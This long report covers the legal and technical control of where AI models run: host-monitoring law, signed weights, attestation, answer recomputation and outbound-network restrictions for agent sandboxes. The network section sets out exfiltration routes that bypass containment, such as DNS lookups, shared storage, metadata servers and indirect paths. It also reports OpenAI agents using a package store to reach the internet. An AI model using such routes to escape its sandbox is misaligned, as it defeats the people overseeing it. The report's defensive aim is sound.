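The closest precedents concern child sexual abuse material. Federal law requires online services to report such material when they discover it, but not to search for it. In *United States v. Miller*, an appeals court held that Google was not acting as a government agent when it compared the hashes of users' files with those of known images, because no law required the comparison. By the same reasoning, Congress could probably require hosts to report undeclared models they already know about, but a duty to scan customers'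 files for such models would be much more vulnerable to a Fourth Amendment challenge.

Even if the host counts as a government agent, the Fourth Amendment applies only where customers can reasonably expect privacy. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose this protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. Lu concludes that billing records and usage measurements are therefore probably unprotected. Encrypted content probably remains protected, because the customer has taken steps to keep the host out. Courts have not settled the point, and the legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued that encrypting content is like writing it in another language, which does not create a right to privacy.

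In June 2026, after Lu's article appeared, the Supreme Court further limited the third-party doctrine in *Chatrie v. United States*. It held by 6 to 3 that police conduct a search when they use a geofence warrant, which covers the phones in a particular area, to obtain phone-location data from a technology company (WilmerHale, *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud*, 2026). This was a search even though the police had asked for only two hours of data (ZwillGen, *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches*, 2026). The Court did not decide whether the search was reasonable and sent that question back to the appeals court (Wisconsin State Public Defender, *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy*, 2026).

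*Chatrie* is about people's movements, and a company's chip rental reveals much less about anyone's private life. Lu's conclusion therefore probably still holds for billing records, but it is less certain for records of traffic to users, which can reveal what individuals do with a model.

Police also generally need a warrant to search further than a private company already has. Appeals courts disagree about whether police may open a file without a warrant when a company's software has flagged it but no employee has viewed it. The same dispute could arise if a host identified stolen weights by their hash and reported them.

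The First Amendment sets another limit by restricting the government's power to compel speech. Lu expects courts to accept a duty to report plain facts, such as how many chips a customer used and when. A duty to judge whether a customer's model could help with malicious activity, like the one the US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024, would face more scrutiny. Lu also argues that the government probably cannot force a host to write software that breaks its own encryption, because the code would contradict the host's public promises. This argument is weaker than the others, since many courts protect code only when it expresses ideas, and decryption software could count as purely functional.

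The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what a host may disclose. It defines a "remote computing service" as one that provides computer storage or processing to the public (official text, GovInfo), which fits a cloud company but not a developer's in-house team. Section 2702 bars these services from knowingly disclosing the contents of communications they hold for customers (reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Voluntary Disclosure of Customer Communications or Records*). Weights that a customer uploads for storage would probably count as contents. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that prompts and answers count as contents, and that the government therefore needs a warrant to get them from an AI company.

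The Act treats records about customers differently. A host may give them to other companies, but may not volunteer them to the government unless an exception applies. If a host suspected that a customer was running a stolen Anthropic model, it could tell Anthropic who the customer was and how many chips it used. The host could volunteer the same record to a regulator only with the customer's consent or under another exception, such as those for life-threatening emergencies and for protecting the host's own rights and property. A law that required routine reports to a regulator would probably have to address this restriction explicitly.

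*Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* (Pell and Salgado, 2026) proposes a single rule under which the government would always need a warrant to compel disclosure of content. It also proposes defining "processing services", which could clarify how the Act applies to rented AI chips.

### General monitoring and data protection in the EU

Article 8 of the EU's Digital Services Act bars any general obligation on intermediary services to monitor the information they transmit or store, or to actively look for signs of illegal activity. These services include hosting, which the Act defines as storing information at a customer's request. The Act's explanatory recitals give cloud computing as an example. A national law that made cloud companies scan every customer's storage for model weights would therefore almost certainly conflict with Article 8.

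It is less clear whether the article covers running workloads. Renting out processing power is not obviously storage, and a chip's power draw is not information the customer asked the host to store. But the ban on making hosts look for illegal activity doesn't depend on the kind of data they examine. If running an undeclared model were illegal, a court might strike down a general duty to search for such models even if hosts used only power readings.

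Narrower duties are easier to defend, since the recitals allow monitoring obligations in specific cases. In 2019, the EU's Court of Justice held that a similar ban in an earlier law did not prevent a national court from ordering Facebook to remove posts identical to one already found unlawful. An order to look for one stolen file by its hash resembles that case. Requiring customers to declare their models should also be compatible with Article 8, as long as hosts don't have to search every workload to check the declarations. The article does not prevent hosts from looking voluntarily. It also has little relevance to a developer's in-house machines, since they store nothing for outside customers.

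The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when a host handles information about identifiable people. Employees' log-ins are personal data and users' prompts often are, but a company's chip hours normally are not. A cloud host is usually a "processor" of its customers' content, which means it must follow the customer's instructions unless the law requires otherwise. If it inspects the content for its own purposes, it becomes responsible for that use and needs a legal basis, such as a legal obligation or a legitimate interest that the privacy of the people concerned does not override.

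The GDPR also requires the host to collect no more personal data than it needs. This favours chip readings over memory scans, though Heim and colleagues caution that even some technical measurements could expose details of a customer's data.

### What hosts have promised

Hosts have also restricted themselves by contract. According to Lu, Amazon promises not to access or use customers' content without their consent, and to disclose it only when the law or a binding order requires it. Microsoft denies its staff access by default and says it builds no back doors into its products. Google's looser terms allow it to process customers' data to provide, secure and monitor its services.

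These promises leave room for some monitoring. Hosts already measure how customers use their machines, for billing and maintenance. Amazon and Google ban illegal activity on their machines, which would presumably include running a stolen model, and Amazon reserves the right to investigate suspected violations. A host with a specific suspicion therefore has a better contractual basis for inspecting a workload than one that scans everybody. US courts disagree about whether customers who accept such terms give up their constitutional protection. Some have ruled that they do, while others have compared them to tenants, who keep their right to privacy even though the landlord may enter.

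### The privacy objection and its replies

Hospitals, banks and AI developers use rented machines for data that they would never show to the operator, so they have reason to object if a host tries to find out what they are running. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are hosts that also develop AI models, so information about a customer's workloads could help them compete with that customer. Once a host has built a tool for finding stolen models, governments may want to use it to find other things.

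Supporters of monitoring can reply that hosts need only metadata, meaning measurements of a workload and not its content, but metadata can also reveal something about what users ask. Rahman and Tajdari show that a host can usually tell whether a chip is training a model without seeing any code, data or weights. But Pouryousef and colleagues also trained classifiers to guess the type of a prompt, such as coding or mathematics, from the encrypted answer. On prompts outside the training data, the classifiers were right 67% of the time, compared with 17% for random guessing. This signal is also the best one for identifying models without opening files. Bills and chip readings reveal less about users, but they can't identify the model.

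The host can avoid much of this conflict by asking customers to declare their models. It then only has to check whether the signals fit the declaration, not identify an unknown model. If a customer has declared a small chatbot but rents 64 chips whose power use rises and falls once a second, the host has good reason to ask what the chips are doing. A customer running a stolen model could still declare a legal model of the same size, and the signals would fit. But a false declaration can itself breach the contract, so if it were discovered, the host could end the service without first proving theft.

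A third option is to inspect content only on suspicion. This is easier to defend than routine scanning under both US and EU law, but it depends on how well founded the suspicion is. In the example with 10,000 workloads, a host that opened files after every alert would search about 200 innocent workloads to find 19 undeclared deployments. It would be fairer to ask the customer first, and to open files only if the answer doesn't fit the signals and there is other evidence, such as a report from the model's developer. If the customer has encrypted everything, the host cannot inspect the workload even then, and can only ask the customer for proof of what is running or stop renting them machines.

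## Proving which model runs: signatures, attestation and recomputation

A host that cannot look inside a customer's machines can ask the customer to prove what those machines run. A signature on the weights file shows who released it. In attestation, the machine's hardware signs a statement about the software it has loaded. With recomputation, a verifier regenerates some of the model's answers to check that the declared model would have produced them. Developers may want the same proofs from hosts, because a host's staff can physically reach the machines that hold a developer's weights.

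### Signed weights

A developer signs a file with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for signing AI models. A model usually consists of several files, so the signing program computes the hash of each one, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest. The signature is stored in a separate file, so the model itself doesn't change.

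Before loading the model, the host's software checks that it trusts the signer and that the signature is valid. It then recomputes the hash of every file and refuses to load the model if any hash differs from the manifest. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, recommends running these checks right after the download and again just before the weights are loaded into memory, since someone could alter the files in between. Developers should also sign the model early, ideally at the end of training, because an insider could tamper with the weights before publication.

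Anyone who fine-tunes or compresses a model has to sign the new version. They can also sign a statement of how they made it, so that each step in the register's record of the model's descent would have an accountable author. The signature is valid even if the statement is false, but it identifies the signer, so others know whom to stop trusting.

Nvidia has signed all of its own models in its online catalogue since March 2025. According to Nvidia's *Model Signature Verification*, its serving software automatically compares checksums to confirm that a download is intact, but customers have to check the signature separately.

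A valid signature proves only that a particular signer approved a particular file. CoSAI points out that it doesn't guarantee the model's performance, fairness or robustness. It also doesn't expose theft, because a stolen copy is identical to the original and passes the check. A thief who controls the machine can also skip the check. A host that loads only signed models is protected from tampered files, but it still has to consult the register to see who may run them.

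The signed file is also often not the one that runs. Many users run a compressed copy that a third party made from the developer's weights. The third party can sign its copy, but the signature doesn't prove that the copy came from those weights. To prove that, a verifier has to repeat the compression and get exactly the same file.

In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) checked whether this was possible for 198 of the 200 most-downloaded collections of models in GGUF, a popular format for compressed models. None of the 198 included enough information. The original weights and calibration data were available for 148, but no publisher had recorded the full software environment used for the compression, and GGUF has no field for it.

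The missing information may be fairly easy to supply. In a trial on four collections, Liu and Tsai added two details the publishers had left out and reproduced seven of eight compressed files bit for bit. They also found a compiler setting that produced identical files on all the platforms they tested, with almost no loss of quality. A host that compresses models itself could use this setting and store the other details in the record of descent.

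Sharif has proposed extending signatures to deployments and single answers, in an individual draft posted with the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. A signature would prove that an answer came from whoever holds the signing key. Proving which model produced the answer also requires tying the key to the model, which attestation can help do.

### Attestation and the release of keys

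In confidential computing, an Intel or AMD processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with keys that the host's software never receives. The protection has to extend to the AI chip, because the weights and prompts pass through its memory too. The *Confidential Computing Primer* from the AI developer Cohere describes a product the company already sells, in which the processor and an Nvidia AI chip authenticate each other and encrypt the link between them, so the host never sees the data in readable form.

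This protection would mean little if the customer or developer couldn't tell whether it was switched on. Attestation provides the evidence, and a developer can make access to its weights depend on it:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and gives the decryption key to a key service, a program that runs on separate machines.
2. The host starts a confidential virtual machine. The processor computes a hash of the software that it loads, known as the measurement, and the AI chip produces a report on its own state.
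3. The processor signs the measurement with a secret key built into the hardware, which the manufacturer has certified. It includes a random number that the key service has just sent, so that nobody can reuse an old statement.
4. The key service checks the signatures and compares the measurement with a list of approved values.
5. If everything matches, the key service sends the decryption key over a connection that only this virtual machine can read. The virtual machine then decrypts the weights inside its protected memory.

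Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* recommends that users check the attestation too before they send sensitive data. Attestation could also help a host whose customer has encrypted everything. The customer could run an approved program that hashes the loaded model and reports the hash to the host, which would learn which model is running without seeing the weights or the prompts.

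The key service can enforce the register by checking for a deployment's entry before it releases a key, and withholding the key if there is none. An administrator who bypasses the orchestrator's admission check by starting a program directly would then have only an encrypted file. Suppose the entry for an invented model, Larch-2, allows 16 chips in cluster B. If someone copies the file to cluster C, the service finds no entry for that environment and withholds the key. The host can also compare the register with the service's log, which is a second record of every launch.

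This works only if the approved software is good. The measurement covers what the machine loaded at the start, so it doesn't change if an intruder later exploits a flaw in that software. The weights usually arrive after the measurement, so the approved program has to check their hash. The key service can't take back a key it has released. One solution is to approve only software that erases the weights unless it gets fresh permission every few hours. Each software update changes the measurement, and someone has to review and approve the new value, which is considerable work for a host that updates its serving software every week.

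Key release cannot control the use of weights that are already available unencrypted. Anyone can run an open-weight model without a key, and so can a thief with an unencrypted copy of a secret one. To control those models, a host would have to refuse every workload that doesn't attest to approved software, and few customers would accept that for ordinary computing.

### What current chips support, and the slowdown

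Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 chips all support confidential computing. The newer Vera Rubin NVL72, which Nvidia says is in full production, extends it to a whole rack. According to VentureBeat, the system encrypts every link among its 72 AI chips and 36 processors. A large model can therefore stay protected even if it needs many chips. But attesting such a rack is harder than attesting a single chip. Nvidia planned to discuss the challenge of treating dozens of chips, processors and switches as one trusted system in a talk at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026).

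*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measures the slowdown for a small Llama model on one H100. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) also tests that chip. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tests a machine with eight B200s. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field.

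| Chip | Workload | Loss of throughput | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Small model, one request at a time | 15% | Cai and colleagues |
| H100 | Same model, 64 requests at a time | 3% | Cai and colleagues |
| H100 | Inference | 4–8%, less with larger batches and inputs | Chrapek and Copik |
| B200 | Inference, well configured | 1–3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| B200 | Inference, poorly configured or unsuited to it | 30–40% | Asad and Grunseid |
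| B200 | Training on eight chips | 10–13% | Asad and Grunseid |

Asad and Grunseid found that calculations run at full speed and that the delay comes from communication. Each instruction the processor sends to the chip takes about 12 microseconds longer because it crosses an encrypted channel. A busy server spreads this delay over many requests, so the loss shrinks under load. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on the H200. Training slows down more because the chips constantly exchange encrypted data with each other. At a 12% loss, a 30-day training run would take about four days longer.

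This protection is probably practical for a public service with many users. Its overhead is less certain for a training run that spans many machines, since Asad and Grunseid tested only one machine. They also left out attestation and start-up time. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites a study in which swapping one model for another was slower in confidential mode, which matters to hosts that often switch models.

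A host can still observe some outward signs of a workload running in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid measured no increase in energy use in this mode, so a host could presumably use a power meter to tell training from inference.

### Attacks by someone with physical access

In 2025, researchers published several attacks on confidential computing, including Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. All three require physical access to the machine and use fairly cheap equipment. In the most serious cases, the researchers extracted the secret keys that Intel processors use to sign attestations. With such a key, an attacker can sign a false statement that an unprotected machine is running approved software. A key service that accepted this statement would send the decryption key to the attacker.

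Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to prevent physical attacks of this kind, and that operators should control who can reach the machines. That is a reasonable answer for a customer who trusts the host to guard the machines and worries mainly about hackers, but it is much less reassuring for a developer who worries about the host itself. Cohere's *Security Model* similarly counts deep physical access to the hardware as a remaining risk, though it lists a malicious operating system and a privileged insider at the cloud provider among the threats that the company's service resists.

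The register can reduce the damage from a key extracted from a processor. An attacker can use that key anywhere if the key service accepts every genuine processor. If the service accepts only processors whose serial numbers are in the register, the attacker has to compromise one of those, inside a guarded building. This helps against outsiders but not against the host's own staff, who are already in the building.

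### The dispute over cloud hosts' staff

In November 2025, Anthropic employees and an outside critic argued publicly about whether the company had promised to protect its model weights from its cloud hosts. Anthropic's safety commitments, the Responsible Scaling Policy, included protecting the weights of certain models from most attackers, including "corporate espionage teams". The policy excluded "sophisticated insiders", defined as insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Claude models from their data centres and also develop their own models.

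The critic argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its commitment. If a senior executive at one of these companies approved it, an espionage team could reach the machines that hold the weights and extract them without much difficulty. The critic thought most readers would take "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff, so the exclusion wouldn't apply to people at another company. The critic didn't expect such a theft, and estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year.

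Anthropic's deputy head of information security replied that the company applied the same protections in cloud environments as everywhere else and had made no exceptions. He said he couldn't discuss particular partnerships. A second Anthropic employee said the critic's scenario fell outside the policy. This employee understood "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorized access to the weights, regardless of employer, and thought more of them worked at Anthropic than at its partners. He wasn't sure why the policy referred to access to systems rather than weights, and said he would push for clearer wording.

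Even on his definition, Anthropic would presumably have to protect the weights from most data-centre technicians and executives, since they probably have no authorization to access the weights and so wouldn't count as sophisticated insiders. The matter then depends on whether they could get the weights out, which he guessed would be quite difficult for them, though he wasn't confident. Another participant pointed out that Amazon designs its servers so that no employee can read customers' data, and that a security firm had reviewed the design and found no gaps. The critic answered that people with unlimited physical access have a long record of defeating such designs.

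Neither side published evidence about the machines that hold Claude's weights, and they ended without agreeing. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* lists model weight security as one of two main reasons to adopt confidential inference, in which data is readable only on servers that can prove they are trustworthy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out design principles and security risks for such systems. The critic took this report as a sign that ordinary data centres didn't yet meet the standard, which is plausible but unproven.

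Nobody in the dispute alleged that a host had stolen anything, but a law that made the host responsible for both the register and the key service would force the developer and the regulator to take the host's word for what happens inside its buildings. The developer could instead run the key service itself, and an independent inspector could check who has had access to the machines. A verifier can also check the host's answers without relying on the host's hardware.

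### Recomputing a model's answers

To check an answer by recomputing it, a verifier needs the prompt, the answer and a trusted copy of the declared model. Sending the same prompt to this copy and comparing the two texts usually fails, even if the host is honest.

Running a model twice on the same prompt can give different answers because computers round numbers. Suppose a machine keeps four significant digits and has to add 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 1,000 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 1,000, and after adding the other 0.4 it rounds to 1,000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1,000.8, which it rounds to 1,001. AI chips do billions of such additions, in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests the machine is handling. A tiny difference can change one word, and every later word depends on it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter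 and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which the same prompt, run 1,000 times on the same software, produced 80 different answers, even though the model always picked its highest-scoring token.

With their own method, Token-DiFR, the verifier avoids this problem by running the prompt and the host's whole answer through the trusted model in one pass instead of generating a new answer. This is often three to five times as fast. At each position, the model gives every possible next token a score. A model normally chooses among high-scoring tokens partly at random, using random numbers generated from a starting value, or seed. If the host shares the seed, the verifier can reproduce those numbers.

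Each token i then has a total of z_i = s_i + T × g_i, where s_i is the model's score, T is the temperature and g_i is the random number. The token with the highest total should be the one in the answer. If it isn't, the verifier records the gap between the two totals. As an illustration, a gap of 0.01 is probably due to rounding, whereas frequent gaps of 3 or 4 suggest a different model or setting. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares this average with those from machines known to use the declared model and settings.

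In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest machines. Karvonen and colleagues scored how well the method separates honest from altered deployments, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, allowing at most 1% false alarms. The method scored above 0.999 with 300 tokens when the model was compressed to four bits per weight. Subtler changes, such as storing the model's working memory less precisely, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. With one of the three models, the method couldn't reliably detect the smallest changes if the honest machines used different kinds of chip. The verifier therefore gets the best results by using the same hardware and software as the host.

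Other methods compare the model's internal calculations instead of its words. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the host records the largest internal values, which rounding affects least, and compresses them into a 258-byte fingerprint for every 32 tokens. The verifier reruns the text and compares the results. In the paper's tests on three models, the method detected every change of model, prompt or precision and raised no false alarms. But Karvonen and colleagues say that its single threshold fails to detect small changes such as quantization. Their own fingerprints, Activation-DiFR, detected four-bit quantization from two tokens.

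These fingerprints show that the declared model processed the text, but a host could have generated the text some other way and run it through the declared model afterwards. Token-DiFR also checks how the output words were selected, which makes it harder to hide data in them.

All of these methods need the weights, so outsiders can use them only on open-weight models. For a secret model, the developer could check its cloud host, but a regulator would need a copy of the weights or a supervised machine on the developer's premises. Thieves could also target the regulator's copy. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) tests recomputation for proprietary models, including their fine-tuning, which could help confirm a record of which model another was derived from. Rounding errors grew as the verifier recomputed longer stretches at a time, but they stayed within tolerance.

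A host could prove mathematically, without sharing the weights, that it ran the right model, but generating the proof takes far too long. Ong and colleagues calculate that one such system would take about 23 days to generate a proof for a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model.

### Checking from the text alone

If the host won't share seeds or fingerprints, a verifier can only study the model's answers. Cai and colleagues found this ineffective for detecting compressed models. Their classifiers did no better than guessing, at about 50% accuracy, when distinguishing a model's answers from those of its compressed version. Another statistical test stopped working when the provider used the compressed model for only 20% of requests.

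*API-TAIL* (2026) reports better results against a provider that sends some requests to a different model. The verifier scores how surprising each answer would be if it came from the declared model, adjusts for the provider's settings, and counts the answers that remain very unusual. With 200 requests, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% at each of 26 honest services. When 10% of the answers came from another model, the method had at least a 69% chance of detecting this in 13 of 16 tests. In the other three tests, which all involved the previous version of the declared model, the chances were 42%, 33% and zero. The method also needs the declared model's weights.

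Changes in settings can also look like a change of model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes an audit that flagged 78% of complete substitutions and only 8% of small changes in temperature. But it also flagged 61% of cases in which only the model's reasoning effort had changed.

### How many answers to check

A verifier can recompute a random sample of answers instead of all of them. Suppose a host secretly uses another model for a share p of its answers, and the verifier checks n answers at random. Each check has a 1 − p chance of missing the substitution, so all n miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance of catching at least one substituted answer is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If 1% of answers are substituted and the verifier checks 300, that chance is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%.

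The number of checks needed depends on the share of substituted answers and hardly at all on the total, so 300 is enough whether the host gives a million answers a day or a billion. Rarer substitutions require proportionally more checks. If only 0.1% of answers are substituted, the verifier needs about 3,000 for the same 95% chance.

The formula assumes that every check is conclusive. If a check recognizes only half of the substituted answers, the chance of catching at least one among 300 checked answers drops to about 78%. False alarms are a bigger problem. If the check wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, the verifier can expect about three false alarms among the 300, as many as the substituted answers. It would then have to recheck the flagged answers with a more sensitive method, or act only when the number of flags is clearly higher than an honest host would produce.

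The host also mustn't know in advance which answers the verifier will check. Cai and colleagues warn that a dishonest provider could recognize test questions and send only those to the genuine model. It is safer for the host to log all its real answers before the verifier chooses which ones to check.

A host that runs a stolen model would leave that model's answers out of the log. Recomputation can confirm that a registered deployment runs the declared model, but it can't detect a deployment that is missing from the register. A verifier could look for one by comparing the log with the capacity of the chips. If a cluster can produce ten billion tokens a day and was busy all day, but the log contains only six billion, the host should have to explain what the chips were doing the rest of the time.

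## Restricting where a workload can connect

A registered deployment with valid attestation can still send out its weights or attack another company if its environment can reach the internet. Hosts therefore set rules for outbound connections. They apply these rules at several points between the workload and the outside because different information about a request is available at each point.

### One request, layer by layer

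Suppose a coding agent has to install a Python package, and its rules allow downloads from PyPI, the public repository for such packages. The agent runs the install command inside a sandbox, an isolated environment for untrusted code.

A sandbox can apply the first restriction on where a workload connects. *Sandlock* (2026) describes a sandbox with a list of permitted protocols and destinations. A supervising program looks up the address of each listed name once, at the start, and then uses only those addresses. An attacker therefore can't get around the list by later redirecting a permitted name to another machine, but a sandbox that runs for weeks could lose contact with a service whose address changes. A sandbox may also have little information about each connection. In the set-up that *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) examines, a guard that checks the agent's commands receives the name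 of the service and the data the agent wants to send, while the sandbox receives only a network address and a port, which is a number that identifies a program on the receiving machine.

The next control is the cluster's network policy, which in Kubernetes applies to pods, groups of containers that run together. According to Kubernetes' *Network Policies*, a pod can connect anywhere until an outbound policy covers it. An administrator sets up default deny by writing a policy that covers every pod in one area of the cluster and permits no destinations. Further policies add permissions, and a connection goes through if any policy allows it. One careless policy can therefore open a connection that no other policy allows, and as of version 1.36 the standard format has no deny rule to override it.

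These policies filter traffic by address and port. They can't single out a website by name, inspect encrypted requests or log what they block. They have no effect unless the cluster has a network plugin that enforces them. Addresses are also a poor way to identify a service like PyPI. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running agents on Kubernetes, points out that the addresses of outside services change, and recommends plugins such as Cilium that accept domain names.

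The installer has to ask a resolver, a server of the domain name system (DNS), for PyPI's address before it can connect. Default deny in Kubernetes blocks this lookup too, so the administrator has to permit it separately. The resolver can refuse names that are not on its list of allowed names. It cannot monitor what the program does with the address, and a program that already knows the address can skip the lookup.

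The request then goes to a proxy, or gateway, which makes the connection for the workload. Most web traffic is encrypted, and a proxy that does not decrypt it can check only where the connection goes. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for testing coding agents that uses this kind of proxy. The proxy rejects a connection if a permitted name leads to an internal address, or if the site name given to the proxy differs from the one in the encryption request.

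The proxy has to decrypt a request to check more than its destination. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes sandboxes that contain the developer's own security certificate, so that the software inside accepts the decryption. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, describes a proxy that compares each decrypted request with an ordered list of rules. The rules can specify the site, the path within the site, and the type of request, such as reading or uploading. Ready-made rules for common package repositories come after these, and the proxy blocks any request that matches no rule.

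The public repository for Go packages also serves later versions of the projects that the agents had to repair, so allowing the whole site would have given them the answers. The developers therefore had to block the specific paths to those versions, and they placed the blocking rules ahead of the rule that allows the repository.

A proxy like this can let the agent download from PyPI and stop it from uploading there. It still can't detect whether a new package is harmful, and an agent could hide a short message in the URL of a page it requests. The proxy also handles all of this traffic in readable form, which makes it a target for attackers.

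The outer firewall is at the edge of the host's network. If all requests go through the proxy, the firewall needs just one rule, which lets only the proxy connect to the internet. This blocks traffic that bypasses the proxy. But the firewall can't distinguish between agents, because all their requests come from the proxy's address.

The host needs a log to trace a victim's complaint to a deployment. In the Beam system, each connection to the shared proxy service carries the identity of its sandbox, and the service logs requests by sandbox. The host can combine this log with the register to find the deployment. A log doesn't block anything by itself, though, and one that lists only sites can't show what data left. *Avalon-M1* also describes an audit mode that records what a policy would block without blocking it. A host can use this mode to test a new allowlist before enforcing it, to avoid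 disrupting users' work.

### Default deny and its usual gaps

NIST's boundary protection control, SC-7, requires an organization to monitor and control communications at its outer boundary and at key points inside. It also requires all outside connections to go through managed interfaces, such as firewalls and gateways. An addition to the control, SC-7(5), requires the organization to deny inbound and outbound traffic by default. This addition is in the moderate and high baselines, according to myctrl.tools' *SC-7 (05) Boundary Protection*, an online copy of the control. But the organization may apply it only at managed interfaces, which could leave every internal service open to every workload.

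Control AC-4, on information flow, covers more of the traffic inside a system. It requires the organization to enforce rules about where information may travel, both within a system and between connected systems. NIST's examples include blocking web requests that don't come from the internal proxy, and the control also applies to name lookups. AC-4 is the better basis for a rule about which sandboxes may contact a package store. But the organization writes its own rules, so a host with very permissive rules could still comply.

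Exceptions can weaken a default-deny rule, and a few, such as cloud storage, appear on almost every allowlist. A training job has to read its data from somewhere, so an administrator permits the storage service's domain. Other customers of that service, including a thief, may use the same domain. The job could then copy model weights into the thief's account without contacting a forbidden address. A safe rule has to permit only the storage areas that belong to the host or customer.

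Private links between networks are another gap. Companies often connect their cloud network to an office or partner network, and administrators tend to treat the addresses on the other side as internal. Traffic over the link may never reach the outer firewall. If a machine at the far end runs a proxy with unrestricted internet access, the workload can connect to the internet through it.

Name lookups can carry data too. A program can look up a name that begins with a piece of stolen data and ends in the thief's domain, and the resolver will forward the whole name to the thief's server. A stolen password fits into one lookup, but if each lookup carries 125 bytes, a terabyte takes 8 billion of them, or about three months at 1,000 a second. In Amazon's cloud, the usual firewalls don't apply to lookups through Amazon's own resolver, as AWS's *Secure your Amazon VPC DNS resolution* explains.

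Cloud machines usually have a metadata server, from which programs can often get temporary credentials for the machine's account. According to Google Cloud's *VPC firewall rules*, a machine can always contact its metadata server, whatever firewall rules the customer sets, so the customer has to block access inside the machine or give the account very few permissions. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, describes sandboxes that try to contact three metadata addresses when they start, and the run fails if any of them responds.

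### Indirect paths

Shared services, such as package stores, create the gap that is hardest to find. A workload can use one or more permitted services as an indirect path to an outside system that its rules don't permit. This requires every connection along the path to be open and every service on it to pass something on, either by design or because of a flaw. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents exploited an internal package store in this way to reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company now builds its controls so that compromising one workload or supporting service is not enough to gain such access.

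A host can check from its own records which connections are open, but it can't reliably check whether a permitted service, such as a package store, will pass data on, because the service may have flaws nobody has found. For a high-risk workload, it is safer to assume that any permitted service with internet access will forward whatever it receives.

Houlamy and colleagues point out that an AI company's interface may offer web search, code execution and file storage as well as the model's answers. An agent could use these tools to browse the web without its traffic passing through the host's proxy. Their system therefore puts a relay in front of the interface. By default, the relay forwards only requests for the model's output. It also adds the password itself, so the agent never has one to use elsewhere.

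The program that runs the agent can also be part of an indirect path. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, the sandbox has no route to some services. If the guard approves a request to one of them, that program makes the request from outside the sandbox.

To find indirect paths, the host starts from the workload's allowlist and lists what each permitted service can connect to. It also has to list the programs that collect data from each service, because a program that reads a file can send it elsewhere. The host then repeats both steps for each new service and program until it finds no more.

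Suppose a sandbox may contact a package store, a results folder and a log server. The package store fetches missing packages from any website, so it gives the sandbox a possible path to the whole internet. The results folder has no internet access, but a reporting program reads it every night and emails outside partners. A search for outbound paths would miss this one if it stopped at the folder. The log server connects to nothing, and only security staff on the same closed network read it, so the search ends there.

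The host can close the first path by using a separate machine to fill the package store and blocking the store's own internet access. It can close the second by limiting the reporting program to a few fixed recipients and a form that contains only numbers. The host has to repeat the search whenever any of these services gets a new permission, even if the sandbox's own rules haven't changed. Kubernetes' standard policies don't include a query tool for this search, so the host needs other software.

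### Keeping the rules out of the workload's reach

Many programs find their proxy through a setting in their own environment. An agent can read and delete that setting, so *Arctic-SWE* relies on the network layer to contain the agent. In *Flowsh* (2026), which describes a command-line tool for agents, the sandbox's only outside connection is a channel to the proxy, so an agent that deletes the setting loses its outside access. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) argues more generally that a network policy is effective only if all traffic passes through the point that enforces it.

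Network rules can be enforced outside the sandbox but on the same machine. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's service for creating the sandboxes in which it trains coding agents. Separate set-up containers install network rules that the agent's container can't change. However, all the containers on a machine share the core of its operating system, and the researchers don't claim that the service protects them from a malicious container on the same machine. An agent that broke out of its container and took over the machine could presumably remove the rules, but a proxy and firewall on other machines would still restrict its connections.

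Rules can also be missing without anyone noticing. In a live check, Yan and colleagues found that all six pods labeled as having outbound traffic blocked could reach the internet. Only a modified version of the software installed the blocking rule, and these pods came from another version. Sandman now applies the label only if it also installs the rule. Kubernetes has a similar weakness: a pod may start unprotected if its network plugin hasn't finished processing a new policy.

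A host should therefore test the restrictions before each run. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) do this by automatically trying to get around the restrictions, for example by using a numerical address or an unusual port. If a required test fails, they discard the sandbox and start a new one.

A workload's owner should be able to request changes to its rules but not make them, and agents should have no rights over the rules. NIST wrote control SC-7(4) for links to outside telecommunications services, but it is a good model for exceptions to an allowlist. As SPARTA's *SC-7(4)* sets out, the organization records why it needs each exception and for how long, reviews the exceptions regularly, and removes those that are no longer justified.

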